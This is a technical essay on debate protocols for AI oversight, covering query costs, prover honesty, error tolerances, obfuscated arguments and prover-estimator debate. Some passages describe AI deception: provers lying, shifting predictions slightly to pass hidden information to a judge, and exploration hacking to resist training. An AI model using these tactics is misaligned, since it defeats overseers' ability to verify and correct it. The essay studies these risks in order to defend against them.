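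The proof of the other direction relies on the verifier reading so few bits that it can only ever look at a polynomial number of places. A table of polynomial length can therefore list everything the verifier might do, and the provers can leave out any round it would never look at.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that using randomness, as surveys do when they sample, only slightly reduces the number of bits a verifier must read. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, a randomised verifier that is wrong up to a third of the time has to read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million-bit input, this is about 17, compared with a minimum of about 20 without randomness.

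These results do not reduce the number of ratings the verifier needs. In a plan with a million steps, the verifier needs about 20 bits to locate the entry on study 57, and a better protocol might save a few bits. If A and B disagree about how readers would judge the study, the verifier still has to survey enough people to measure the share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how queries to human values would affect the total.

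Real raters also need time to read the query. In Theorem 6.2, the verifier's time is O(K² + l log T), which adds the number of ratings to the length of the query because an oracle answers any query in one step. With real people, the total amount of reading is the number of ratings multiplied by the length of the query, since every rater has to read it. If the passage about study 57 is 300 words long, 20 million raters read six billion words in total, and even 59,000 raters read almost 18 million.

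## What the protocols assume about honesty and accurate prediction

The verifier asks raters only about a step that B disputes, however many raters it surveys. Every other judgement in the transcript is a model's prediction, so the result depends on what the provers know about people and what they report. *How to Avoid Debate* lists three requirements for debate: both models must have the right incentives, both must have the same computing ability, and one must be truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definitions are less demanding about computing ability but much more demanding about knowledge of human judgement.

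| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A given prover reports its predictions honestly | Not assumed |
| An honest strategy exists, is affordable and wins | Proved |
| Training finds the honest strategy | Hoped for, with an argument from game theory |
| An honest prover's predictions match what raters say | Assumed |

### What an opponent may do

The guarantees hold even if an opponent reports false predictions and chooses its supposedly random numbers to its own advantage. They also hold however much computing power the opponent has, so the two models don't need to be equally powerful, as long as the one on the correct side can carry out the plan.

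The protocols require all parties to have equal knowledge of people. Every party queries the same oracle, so no opponent can know more about the raters than the honest prover does. In practice, a larger model may predict human answers better than a smaller one. It could then win by pointing out the smaller model's mistakes, even when the smaller model is defending a true claim.

The theorem is conditional on one model being truthful and does not assume that any particular model will be. If the prover on the correct side plays honestly, the verifier probably reaches the right decision. The theorem gives no guarantee if one prover lies and the other misses or ignores the lie, so a developer needs some reason to expect honest play.

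### Why honest play should pay

Brown-Cohen and colleagues look for this reason in game theory. Each question defines a separate zero-sum game between A and B, in which a strategy is a program for playing the whole debate. In the deterministic protocol, honesty always earns the prover on the correct side the maximum payoff. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for that prover, meaning that no other strategy can do better against any opponent.

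Honesty is not a dominant strategy for A when human answers are random. Before B learns to stop a debate, an honest A whose plan ends in "yes" two times in three wins about two debates in three, but an A that claims a probability of 1 at the last step wins them all. Once B plays honestly, the inequalities in the proof imply that A can win at most about 71 per cent of debates on the same question, so it has little to gain from lying.

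The game also gives a prover on the wrong side no reason to be honest. In the deterministic protocol, if A is on the wrong side, its payoff against an honest B is zero whether or not it lies, and it can beat a careless B only by lying. A model that plays both sides in self-play will therefore practice lying, and its outputs can be trusted only to the extent that B can catch the lies.

None of this shows that training will reach the honest strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions algorithms that learn the equilibrium of a debate game efficiently even though the number of strategies may be exponential. Whether the usual training of a language model also reaches that equilibrium is an empirical question.

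The type of equilibrium may also affect how stable training is. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which every dishonest strategy for the first player has a reply that beats it, but the reply can depend on the lie in complicated ways. Li and colleagues give a protocol for the same class of problems that restores a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does, and argue that this makes training much more stable.

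A model could also resist training. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the case of exploration hacking, in which a player withholds its best answers so that training never samples and reinforces them. The game's payoffs would still favour honesty, but the player would not make the moves that earn them during training.

### Sincere mistakes count as dishonesty

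In these theorems, an honest prover is one that follows the protocol using the true oracle. A model that sincerely predicts that readers will find study 57 flawed, when they would find it sound, is not using the true oracle. It therefore counts as dishonest, just as a liar does, and the theorems give it no guarantees.

AISI lists the gap between provable honesty and provable correctness as an open problem, with prover-estimator debate in mind. Existing theorems concern correct answers, and they allow a debate to output anything when a question has no perfect answer. A weaker guarantee would be that the model gives its real best guess. Under AISI's first suggested definition, roughly, a model is honest if no simple test can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance.

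Until someone proves such a theorem, an honest prover has to be an accurate one. How accurate depends on the protocol.

### Ten thousand predictions without a mistake

In the deterministic protocol, A loses if B names a single false entry. Suppose A sincerely predicts 10,000 human answers, and each prediction has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is

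(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

An opponent that finds every mistake would therefore beat this A about 63 per cent of the time, even though A's claim is true. A needs an error rate below about 1 in 14,400 to win more than half its debates.

| Error rate per prediction | No mistake in 300 predictions | No mistake in 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 0.005% |
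| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 90% |

B has an easier task than A because it only has to be right about the one entry it names, while A has to be right about all of them. Suppose A tells one lie in a transcript of 10,000 predictions, and B's own predictions are wrong 1 time in 10,000. When B checks the transcript, it disagrees with the lie and, on average, with one correct entry. If B names one of these disagreements at random, it picks the lie about 63 per cent of the time. It would do better by naming the one it is most sure of.

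Part of this severity comes from assuming that errors are independent, which the calculation does but the theorem does not. Models probably make similar mistakes on similar questions. If A made the same number of mistakes overall but in batches of ten, about 90 per cent of its transcripts would contain none. The calculation also assumes that the opponent finds every mistake, which a real model may not do.

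Another part comes from the protocol's rules, which let B win by naming a false prediction that has no effect on the conclusion. For example, A loses if it wrongly predicts that readers would reject one small study, even though the error may hardly change the pooled result on caffeine. A verifier could safely be more lenient if the plan tolerates some wrong answers, but not if the conclusion depends on every answer, as with the contract in which all 500 clauses must pass.

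When A also writes the plan, this strictness may affect which plans it proposes. A can reduce its risk by choosing a plan with few human judgements, or easily predicted ones, but this won't always be the best plan for the question.

### A tolerance of one part in 600

The stochastic protocol allows only a small error. With d = 150K and K = 1, the verifier's tolerance of 1/(4d) is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Half of that covers sampling error in the survey, which leaves 1/(8d), or about 0.08 points, for A's own error.

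In the proof, the prover estimates each probability by sampling the true oracle many times, but the completeness argument only requires each estimate to be within 1/(8d) of the truth. The argument therefore also works for a model that predicts the probability directly, provided the model is that accurate on every query. So the theorem already allows A's oracle to be slightly wrong, though the allowed error of 0.08 points is very small.

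A model whose predictions of human opinion were always off by one percentage point would be impressively accurate. With K = 1, errors of this size change the plan's chance of ending in "yes" by at most one point, so they hardly matter to the answer. But if B challenges any of these predictions, A almost certainly loses. B could then win every debate by stopping it at the first divided judgement, whether or not A's claim was true, so the developer would learn nothing about the claim from the verdict.

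Most of this strictness, like most of the 20 million ratings, is an artefact of the proof. Setting d = 20K raises A's allowance to about 0.6 points when K = 1. But there is a limit to how much better constants can help, because if every prediction is off by e, the plan's result can move by as much as Ke. The correct side starts with a probability of at least 2/3 and has to stay above 1/2, so e cannot safely exceed 1/(6K), even with perfect surveys.

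| Plan | K | A's allowance in the published proof | With d = 20K | Limit of 1/(6K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's verdict on a randomly chosen study | 1 | 0.08 points | 0.6 points | 17 points |
| Majority vote over 300 answers, 90 per cent agreement | 2 | 0.04 points | 0.3 points | 8 points |
| Majority vote over 300 answers, opinion almost evenly split | 13 | 0.006 points | 0.05 points | 1.3 points |
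| Approve a contract only if readers accept all 500 clauses | 190 | 0.0004 points | 0.003 points | 0.09 points |

The last column shows how much a plan's sensitivity limits the allowable prediction error, regardless of the proof. A model might plausibly predict opinion to within 17 points. Even with better constants in the proof, it could not defend the contract plan if its errors exceeded a tenth of a point.

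The protocol also gives A no way to express uncertainty about its prediction. Suppose A's past experience shows that, in studies like number 57, the share of readers who see a flaw is 60 per cent half the time and 80 per cent the other half. If A cannot tell which case it faces, its best single estimate is 70 per cent. That estimate is well calibrated, but it is ten points off in either case, so it fails the verifier's test.

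Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) calculate how small errors affect this protocol's outcome in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They consider an A that shifts all its reported probabilities by the same small amount. Against an honest B, a shift of less than 1/(16d), about 0.04 points for K = 1, barely changes A's chance of winning. For example, if the plan ends in "yes" two times in three, A wins between 65 and 68 per cent of the time. Larger shifts are increasingly likely to provoke a challenge that A loses.

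In their model, A makes the shift deliberately and uses its direction to convey information unrelated to the verdict. For example, a prover might correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The amount of information revealed grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until nothing remains to reveal. With a shift of 1/2,400, this product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this channel matters mainly in very long debates. But a prover can still have room to pursue another aim when the verdict is correct and the predictions are nearly accurate.

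The verifier sees only the numbers, so the same calculation applies to an honest model whose predictions are always slightly too high. This is a problem for the remedy that Holland and colleagues propose, which lets B challenge the average error over the last N steps. A loses if this average is 1/(4d√N) or more, which is about 0.017 points for K = 1 and N = 100. If A is honest but its predictions are all 0.05 points too high, it would pass the test on any single step and fail the test on the average. The verifier would also have to survey raters about every judgement in those 100 steps. Catching smaller lies therefore requires better predictions from honest provers and more work from people.

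### Mistakes that both provers make

So far B has noticed A's errors. But developers would train both provers from the same model, so the two copies may well make the same mistake. Suppose both wrongly predict that real readers would find study 57 flawed. A writes the prediction, B sees no reason to object, and no rater hears about study 57.

In effect, the debate then runs the plan using the model's beliefs about people instead of the people themselves. This does limited damage if the plan is not too sensitive. With K = 1, a shared error of ten percentage points on every query raises a false claim's chance of success from 1/3 to at most about 43 per cent, so the correct side still has the advantage. For the contract plan, a shared error of 0.2 percentage points per clause can do as much damage as the small lies that raised the chance of approval from 22 to 61 per cent, and B cannot catch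 it because B makes the same error.

The natural reply is that training rewards B for finding such errors, so whichever copy notices a shared mistake can gain from it. The rater's answer then becomes training data, and since A and B come from the same model, a single correction can improve the predictions of both. On this view, training should eventually remove shared errors.

For this to happen, B has to try the challenge. In the published deterministic protocol, B loses nothing by trying, because it must name some step even if it has found nothing wrong. If it picks at random among 300 predictions, it will find a given mistake about once in 300 debates. A mistake that recurred in each of 10,000 training debates would be found about 33 times. One that occurred in only a few debates would probably go unnoticed. If the rules let B accept the transcript instead, B might never find these mistakes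 by chance.

In the stochastic protocol, a challenge stops the debate, so B gives up the chance that the remaining coin flips would end in "no". If B wins 30 per cent of debates of a certain kind by staying silent, a challenge is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 30 per cent of the time. If B trusts its own predictions and they agree with A's, it has no reason to expect a challenge to succeed. The very tight tolerance in the published proof would make challenges succeed often, but only because they would also succeed against predictions that were good enough for the plan. A looser tolerance protects sincere provers but allows small errors that A and B share to go uncorrected.

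After training, no raters take part, and nothing can correct a mistake that both sides share. If B raises no objection, this means only that the model, playing B, found no flaw in its own work.

Experiments on discussions between language models suggest that shared errors are common. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions by hand and attributed 65 per cent of the failures to models reinforcing one another's false assumptions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had three models answer questions and then discuss them. Discussion did little better than a majority vote over their first answers, and it consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer.

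However, these models were not competing in a zero-sum game and had not been trained to win by exposing one another's mistakes. The results show that talking does not remove shared errors, but they leave open whether B's reward would remove them.

A developer could also use different models for A and B, which the theorems allow. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes a round-table discussion in which mixing model families brought the largest gain, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. It also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, using a different second model will offer less protection for the most capable systems, which people most need help to check.

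The developer could also measure the shared errors directly by sending some undisputed predictions to raters. If 1,000 randomly chosen predictions were all right, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 0.3 per cent. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, which is still too high for the 10,000-step transcript, the raters would have to check about 30,000 predictions and find no mistakes.

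### Provers with an imperfect oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how much AI systems know about human judgement. They ask whether the theorems could still hold if the provers had only an approximately correct oracle O′, while the verifier kept the true one.

Later work has only partly answered this. According to AISI, the completeness proof for prover-estimator debate also requires the prover to estimate probabilities accurately, because the prover uses these estimates to decide which part of the argument to pursue. AISI lists reducing this requirement as an open problem.

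Li and colleagues remove the requirement for B. In their protocol, A splits a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true, and everyone agrees in advance on how the answers combine. For example, A might say that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. If A lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the assumption, but most papers do not support it, then at least a sixth of all the papers are false entries on the list. B picks a paper from the list at random and finds a false entry with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

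B only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, not which of them A has misreported. This makes the protocol promising for catching errors that A and B share, since B can pick a paper on which its own prediction agrees with A's, and the human judgement at the end can then show that both were wrong.

The method fails if the argument is too sensitive to false entries. If A says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false entry could reverse the result, and B would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, A therefore loses if B shows that the argument is too sensitive. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, measures how sensitive an argument is. Whenever A's conclusion is wrong, the best way of sampling finds a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with two thirds of the papers, ρ is 4.

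A paper may need another debate, so the sampling can continue through d levels. A false claim then loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this minimum is 1 in 1,024, so the provers have to repeat the debate many times to expose a liar reliably. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if each step of the argument has sensitivity ρ or more and the parties can learn about human judgement only by asking.

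The theorem still assumes that an honest A gives only correct answers. With one level and ρ = 4, a few mistakes would do little harm. If B samples as the protocol prescribes, a sincere A that is wrong about 1 per cent of the papers on its list loses 1 per cent of debates, while a liar loses at least 25 per cent. A developer could tell them apart after a few dozen runs. With five levels, a liar may lose only about 0.1 per cent of debates, less often than a sincere A that gets 1 per cent of the final answers wrong, so deep arguments still need very accurate provers.

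### A verifier with an imperfect oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether debate could still work if the verifier's oracle, which represents human judgement, were wrong on some queries. The errors might fall on a random set of queries, or on any set up to a certain size, including the worst possible one. Their stochastic theorem covers variation between raters, but it assumes that the raters' overall distribution of answers is correct.

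If raters are consistently wrong about some type of study, training rewards a prover for predicting the wrong answer. A prover that is honest in the theorems' sense would then report what the raters will say, even if it has better evidence about the study. *How to Avoid Debate* partially solves this for a single prover, with protocols for computations whose output stays correct despite a small share of wrong oracle answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines a structured argument that a system trained by debate is safe, argues that random errors in judging should cancel out over training and that only systematic ones are a concern. AISI still lists systematic human error as unsolved, and asks whether a protocol could stop provers from asking people questions that exploit their biases.

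## Questions that provers can answer and human raters cannot

In the protocols described so far, raters may disagree or be wrong, but they always have an answer. On harder questions, a competent rater would say "I don't know". Suppose some students dropped out of study 57, the researchers adjusted their results for this, and the question for the review is whether the adjustment made caffeine look better than it is. A model that has learned from thousands of similar studies may be able to tell. But if it predicts what a rater would say, the accurate prediction is "I don't know", which leaves the question unanswered.

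The model could instead justify its answer in steps small enough for a rater to judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a reason to expect such steps exist. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and a model's reasoning are both computations, the version of that reasoning that people can check is at most polynomially longer than the original.

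The human version may still be far too long to write down. In the post's example, it takes about as many steps as there is text in the model's training data, while the model's learned shortcuts take the hundredth root of that number of steps. The O(T log T) bound on an honest prover's time is then useless, because T is the number of steps in the human version.

### Two oracles and a recursive debate

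The post models this situation with two oracles. H stands for human judgement, and D stands for what the provers know, including any shortcuts they learned in training. Each oracle answers a query with 0, 1 or "don't know". D can answer every query that H can, and some that H cannot.

If D had no connection with H, people could not check answers that only D can give. The post therefore assumes that a program consulting only H can reproduce any answer of D, in a number of steps that depends on the length of the query. For the dropout question, these steps might be a thousand small questions about who left the study and what the adjustment assumed about them.

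A recursive debate avoids writing out most of these steps. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 steps, each with a query to D, and each of D's answers takes 1,000 steps to justify to people. The full justification has a million steps. A debate with two levels goes as follows:

1. A carries out the plan using D and writes a transcript of 1,000 entries.
2. B names an entry that is supposedly wrong.
3. A writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind that entry.
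4. B names one of these steps, and the verifier checks it with at most one query to a rater.

A writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With three levels of 1,000 steps each, A would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

### Obfuscated arguments

This saving depends on B knowing which entry to name. But A can now write "yes" or "no" where D's answer is "don't know". If one of A's 1,000 answers is false and D cannot answer any of the queries, neither prover knows which answer is false. B then has to check them all, which takes a million steps again. An argument like this, whose flaw neither prover can feasibly locate, is called an obfuscated argument.

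The standard example, from cryptography, is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A claims that the number is prime, divides the range below it into 1,000 intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these statements are false. B knows that A is lying but cannot tell which statements are false, and a random guess has at most a 1 in 500 chance of finding one. A then divides the interval B picks in the same way, and it would take about 200 such divisions to reach a single number.

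Lying takes A almost no effort here, since A does not need to know the factors either. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* points out that a judge would also have trouble telling this dishonest argument from an honest one. The honest side can present a long proof that the fast test works, and the dishonest side can reply that the proof has a flaw it cannot locate. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

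Barnes and Christiano do not think this example threatens debate, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string, in front of human judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

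The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. The debater defends each subclaim in the same way. After ten subclaims, a wrong answer rests on about five that are false, but these sound just like the true ones.

Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, trees of honest argument had about 30 claims with less than half of each tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater. They concluded that people could trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument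 is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

An early proposed remedy was to make A prove that it can solve problems of the kind it claims to solve. In the factoring example, B could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of A whether the product has factors in a given interval. B knows the answer, so it can detect a false reply from A. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls such a question a trapdoor. The remedy works only if B can make up solved problems that look just like the real ones, and for some cryptographic puzzles even one solved problem is hard to produce. A commenter also objected that the fresh copy of A could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody knew how to complete this protocol, and promised a different one.

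### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes that protocol, calling A and B Alice and Bob. A still argues for an answer, but B only estimates how likely each of A's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. A has to show that the estimates are wrong.

A begins by answering the question, and B states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability then gives A a small reward if the result agrees with A's answer. The main debate repeats the following steps:

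1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into a few subclaims, with a rule for how their answers settle the claim.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from B's probabilities gives an answer to every subclaim, and the rule turns these into an answer to the claim. If this is "yes" more often than B said, B's estimates are inconsistent, and A gains on average if it named the right direction. If A named the wrong direction, it loses the same amount.
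5. A picks one subclaim on which B is supposedly wrong, and it becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge. A separate copy of A, which has not seen the debate, supplies the evidence the claim refers to, so A cannot tailor the evidence to the path the debate took. A rater then judges the claim, and A gains or loses the difference between the rater's answer and B's probability, again depending on whether A named the right direction. B's payoff is always the negative of A's.

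The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the comparison with human judgement matters most. Here ρ is the measure of an argument's sensitivity that Li and colleagues use.

### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever B's probability estimate for each subclaim is off by at most e, the claim's probability is off by at most ρe. This resembles the K-Lipschitz condition for random answers, but it applies to each split separately.

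The table covers a claim with five subclaims, all true. Its last column gives the payoff an honest A can secure after four splits, which is 1/ρ⁵.

| The claim holds if | ρ | Largest error in the claim if each subclaim is off by 10 points | Payoff an honest A can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one subclaim is true | 1 | 10 points | 1 |
| At least three are true | 5/3 | 17 points | 0.08 |
| At least four are true | 5/2 | 25 points | 0.01 |
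| All five are true | 5 | 50 points | 0.0003 |

A July 2026 revision of the formal paper on the protocol corrected an error in the 2025 definition of stability. The old definition considered only estimates that stay close to the truth whatever the answers to the other subclaims. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration, if B gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, it should give the claim about 95 per cent, which is reasonable if the doubts are independent. But B can also say that there is a 10 per cent chance that all the subclaims are false together. Each subclaim then still has a probability of 90 per cent, and so does the claim.

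The revised definition allows for doubts that occur together in this way, so ρ cannot fall below 1 for any argument that false subclaims could overturn. The 2025 version's theorem that enough independent evidence reduces ρ to one half no longer holds as stated. Adding evidence does not by itself lower ρ, either. If a majority of 101 true subclaims decides the claim, ρ is about 1.98, slightly higher than with five.

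### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

Suppose the claim that caffeine improves learning is decided by a majority of five subclaims, all of which are true. The claim is split once, and a rater can then judge each subclaim. With ρ = 5/3, the initial reward is 0.36, the consistency check has a weight of 0.6, and the comparison with the rater has a weight of 1.

If B honestly says that the claim is certain, A earns 0.36 and nothing more. If B says 50 per cent instead, A earns only 0.18 at the start, but B now has two ways to continue, and both are costly:

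- B can give true estimates for the subclaims. These imply that the claim is certain, so A, having said that 50 per cent was too low, gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- B can keep the estimates consistent with 50 per cent. The least it can do is to reduce each subclaim to 70 per cent. A picks one, the rater confirms it, and A gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.30.

A earns 0.48 in either case, more than it would have earned against an honest B. The general proof of completeness works the same way. B can pass an error down from round to round, but stability limits how much the error can shrink at each split, and the growing stakes make up for the shrinkage. When B returns to the truth, or the debate reaches a rater, A recovers more than it lost.

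### Why B can keep up with a liar

Suppose A splits a false claim into 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither prover can tell which. B says so, and gives each subclaim a 1 per cent chance of being false. These estimates agree with B's view that the claim is false, so A gains nothing from the consistency check. If A then picks a subclaim and argues that B's 99 per cent probability of its being true is too low, A gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

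The general proof extends this to every strategy A might use. It constructs B's estimates step by step, starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If A can profit by betting against the estimates, something in A's strategy distinguishes them from the true answers. The proof uses this to correct the estimates, and repeats until A can gain almost nothing. The number of corrections does not depend on how hard the subclaims are. Each correction uses A's strategy as a component, so the computation B needs is a multiple of A's.

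B's estimates are then indistinguishable from the truth, but only to A and only on average over many questions. They may be far from the truth on a question that A cannot answer either. A still loses its advantage, since it can exploit only the errors it can detect.

The proof shows that such a B exists but gives no way to find one, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Training would have to find B instead. The formal paper suggests updating B several times for each update of A, so that A always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

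"Comparable cost" is also true only in a loose sense. With q subclaims in each split, the revised proof's upper bound on the size of B's strategy grows with 2³ᑫ, so q must stay small. For five subclaims per split, four splits, ρ = 5/3 and a target error of 1 per cent, the bound is about four trillion uses of A's strategy for each bit of the question, not counting an unstated constant. A real B might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

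### What the theorems guarantee

Let d be the number of splits. In the revised version, the two guarantees are as follows:

- **Completeness:** If A can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, A can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computing power B has.
- **Soundness:** Whatever A does, a B of limited size can hold A's average payoff to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the share of questions that A answers correctly and η is a small number. B's size grows with 1/η².

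Answering correctly is therefore A's best policy if B responds well. If each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a share ε of questions, A answers less than a share 5ε of them wrongly at equilibrium, or less than 5 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only on average over questions, and the verdict on any single question may depend on chance.

Soundness does not require stability. If a true answer has only a fragile argument, B can deny the claim by slightly shifting its estimate of each subclaim, and A may not earn the promised payoff. The developer then doesn't get the answer, even though the model may well know it. Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because B can still keep A's payoff low when A lies.

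In practice, the developer has to check the payoffs. Suppose 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is 0.078 and η is negligible. If A earns 0.070 on average against a strong B, the theorem guarantees that it answers about 90 per cent of questions correctly. If A earns 0.010, the guarantee falls to about 13 per cent, and the developer should not rely on its answers. A high payoff against a weak B is not evidence that A answers correctly, because A may have earned it by lying.

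### What each party still has to know

This protocol does not assume honesty either, but an honest A needs to know the answers to the main question and to every subclaim it puts forward. A also chooses where to continue, so it has to recognise which of B's estimates is furthest from the truth.

Barnes, who described the original problem, doubts that this covers the difficult cases. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praises the technical work but says that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also ignore honest arguments that look the same. One example is a mathematical proof in which every step must hold. If A repeatedly splits a proof of T steps in half, ρ is 2 at each split, and an honest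 A can secure only 1/(2T).

She sees two ways around the problem. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, or that models may usually have a compact and stable argument for what they know. A model that learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation might be an exception, because its knowledge comes from many small patterns rather than a chain of reasons. The second is a better protocol, which might detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument was flawed, and accept even long and fragile arguments in those cases. Irving agreed with her assessment and hoped for more experiments with human participants.

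B can be uncertain about the subclaims, but it needs access to whatever A knows. A commenter asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B does not. Irving replied that in the theory both players have the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model, and that B could also be allowed to see A's reasoning. If A were a much stronger model, it could make arguments that B could not defend against.

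One human rater's answer settles the last claim. The reward for that claim is proportional to the gap between the rater's answer and B's estimate, so even if raters were divided, one chosen at random would give the right reward on average. (The theorem itself assumes that each claim has a fixed answer.) In the formal protocol, a fixed rule handles the earlier consistency checks. In the post, a judge compares B's estimates in each round, which would require either more human work or a model to do the judging.

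The rater's answer also has to be right. One commenter imagined raters who find negatively worded claims improbable whatever their content. With such raters, A could choose its wording so that B must contradict either the rater at the end or its own earlier estimates, and lose either way. Irving replied that debate only speeds up a much larger check, in which people would examine every branch of the argument. If their bias would spoil the full check, debate does not remove the problem. A safety case based on this protocol would therefore need separate evidence that people answer the final questions well.

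## Single-prover proofs when the oracle is a human

Debate needs a second model to find the first one's mistakes. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers the same class of problems with one prover, so a developer who could use it would not need an honest opponent. But its proof requires the verifier to evaluate the computation at points that mean nothing to a person.

### From logic to arithmetic

The proof begins by replacing logic with arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. These polynomials agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1. They also have values at other numbers, such as x = 37, and the verifier uses those values to catch a cheating prover.

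The numbers belong to a finite field, such as the integers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 101. Suppose a prover falsely claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, when it is true for only three.

1. The prover has to send a formula for the number of true cases at each value of x. The correct formula is x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. To reach a total of four, the prover must send a different line, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
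2. The verifier picks a random x, say 37. The false line gives 75 there and the correct one gives 38. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the prover is still defending a false claim unless the verifier happened to pick that point.
3. The prover sends a line in y to support the value 75, and the verifier picks a random y, say 58.
4. The verifier works out x + y − xy at x = 37 and y = 58, which is 70 modulo 101, and compares it with the value of the prover's line.

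A cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/101, about 2 per cent, and a larger field makes this negligible. The same method works with 100 variables and 2¹⁰⁰ cases, far too many to count directly as we could with four. Problems in PSPACE also mix "for every" with "there is", and Shamir's proof needs extra steps to keep the polynomials simple. The last step is still to evaluate a formula at a random point of the field.

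### Why a reader cannot answer

Now suppose a human judgement replaces the formula. Let x be 1 if a study had a control group, let y be 1 if it reported how many students dropped out, and let the oracle answer 1 if a competent reader would trust the study. Readers can judge all four kinds of study. But in the last step the verifier would have to ask about a study whose value for "had a control group" is 37 and whose value for "reported dropouts" is 58. No such study exists, and a reader's guess would not help, because the proof needs the exact value of a polynomial that passes through the answers to the four meaningful questions.

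The verifier could calculate that value from people's answers, but in general it would need an answer to every possible query. That takes four answers if queries are two bits long, but roughly 10³⁰ if they are 100 bits long, which is about a dozen characters of text.

### What a random oracle rules out

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has the same arbitrary oracle. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that Shamir's theorem does not relativise. They gave all parties a random oracle, in which an independent coin toss permanently fixes each answer. With probability 1 over these tosses, some problem in PSPACE has no single-prover proof.

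Their example is whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the n-bit questions. A machine with little memory can find out by asking all 2ⁿ questions in turn, but a verifier has time for far fewer. For n = 20 there are about a million questions, and a verifier that asks 1,000 of them has a 0.1 per cent chance of asking a typical one. Changing the oracle's answer to that question changes the number of "yes" answers from odd to even. A prover can still send the messages that worked for the original oracle, and the verifier will rarely notice the change, so it must give the wrong verdict for one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues extended the result to several cooperating provers.

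Two competing provers can easily solve the same problem. They halve the range in each round, as in the debate about prime numbers. After 20 rounds they disagree about only one question, and the verifier asks the oracle that question. This works for any oracle, and the 2018 theorem on debate relativises for the same reason.

AISI's alignment team has drawn a rule of thumb from this, which *How to Avoid Debate* quotes: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is because a verifier can ask people questions but has no formula for their answers. The rule may not always hold, since human answers are far from random and someone may yet find structure in them that a proof could use.

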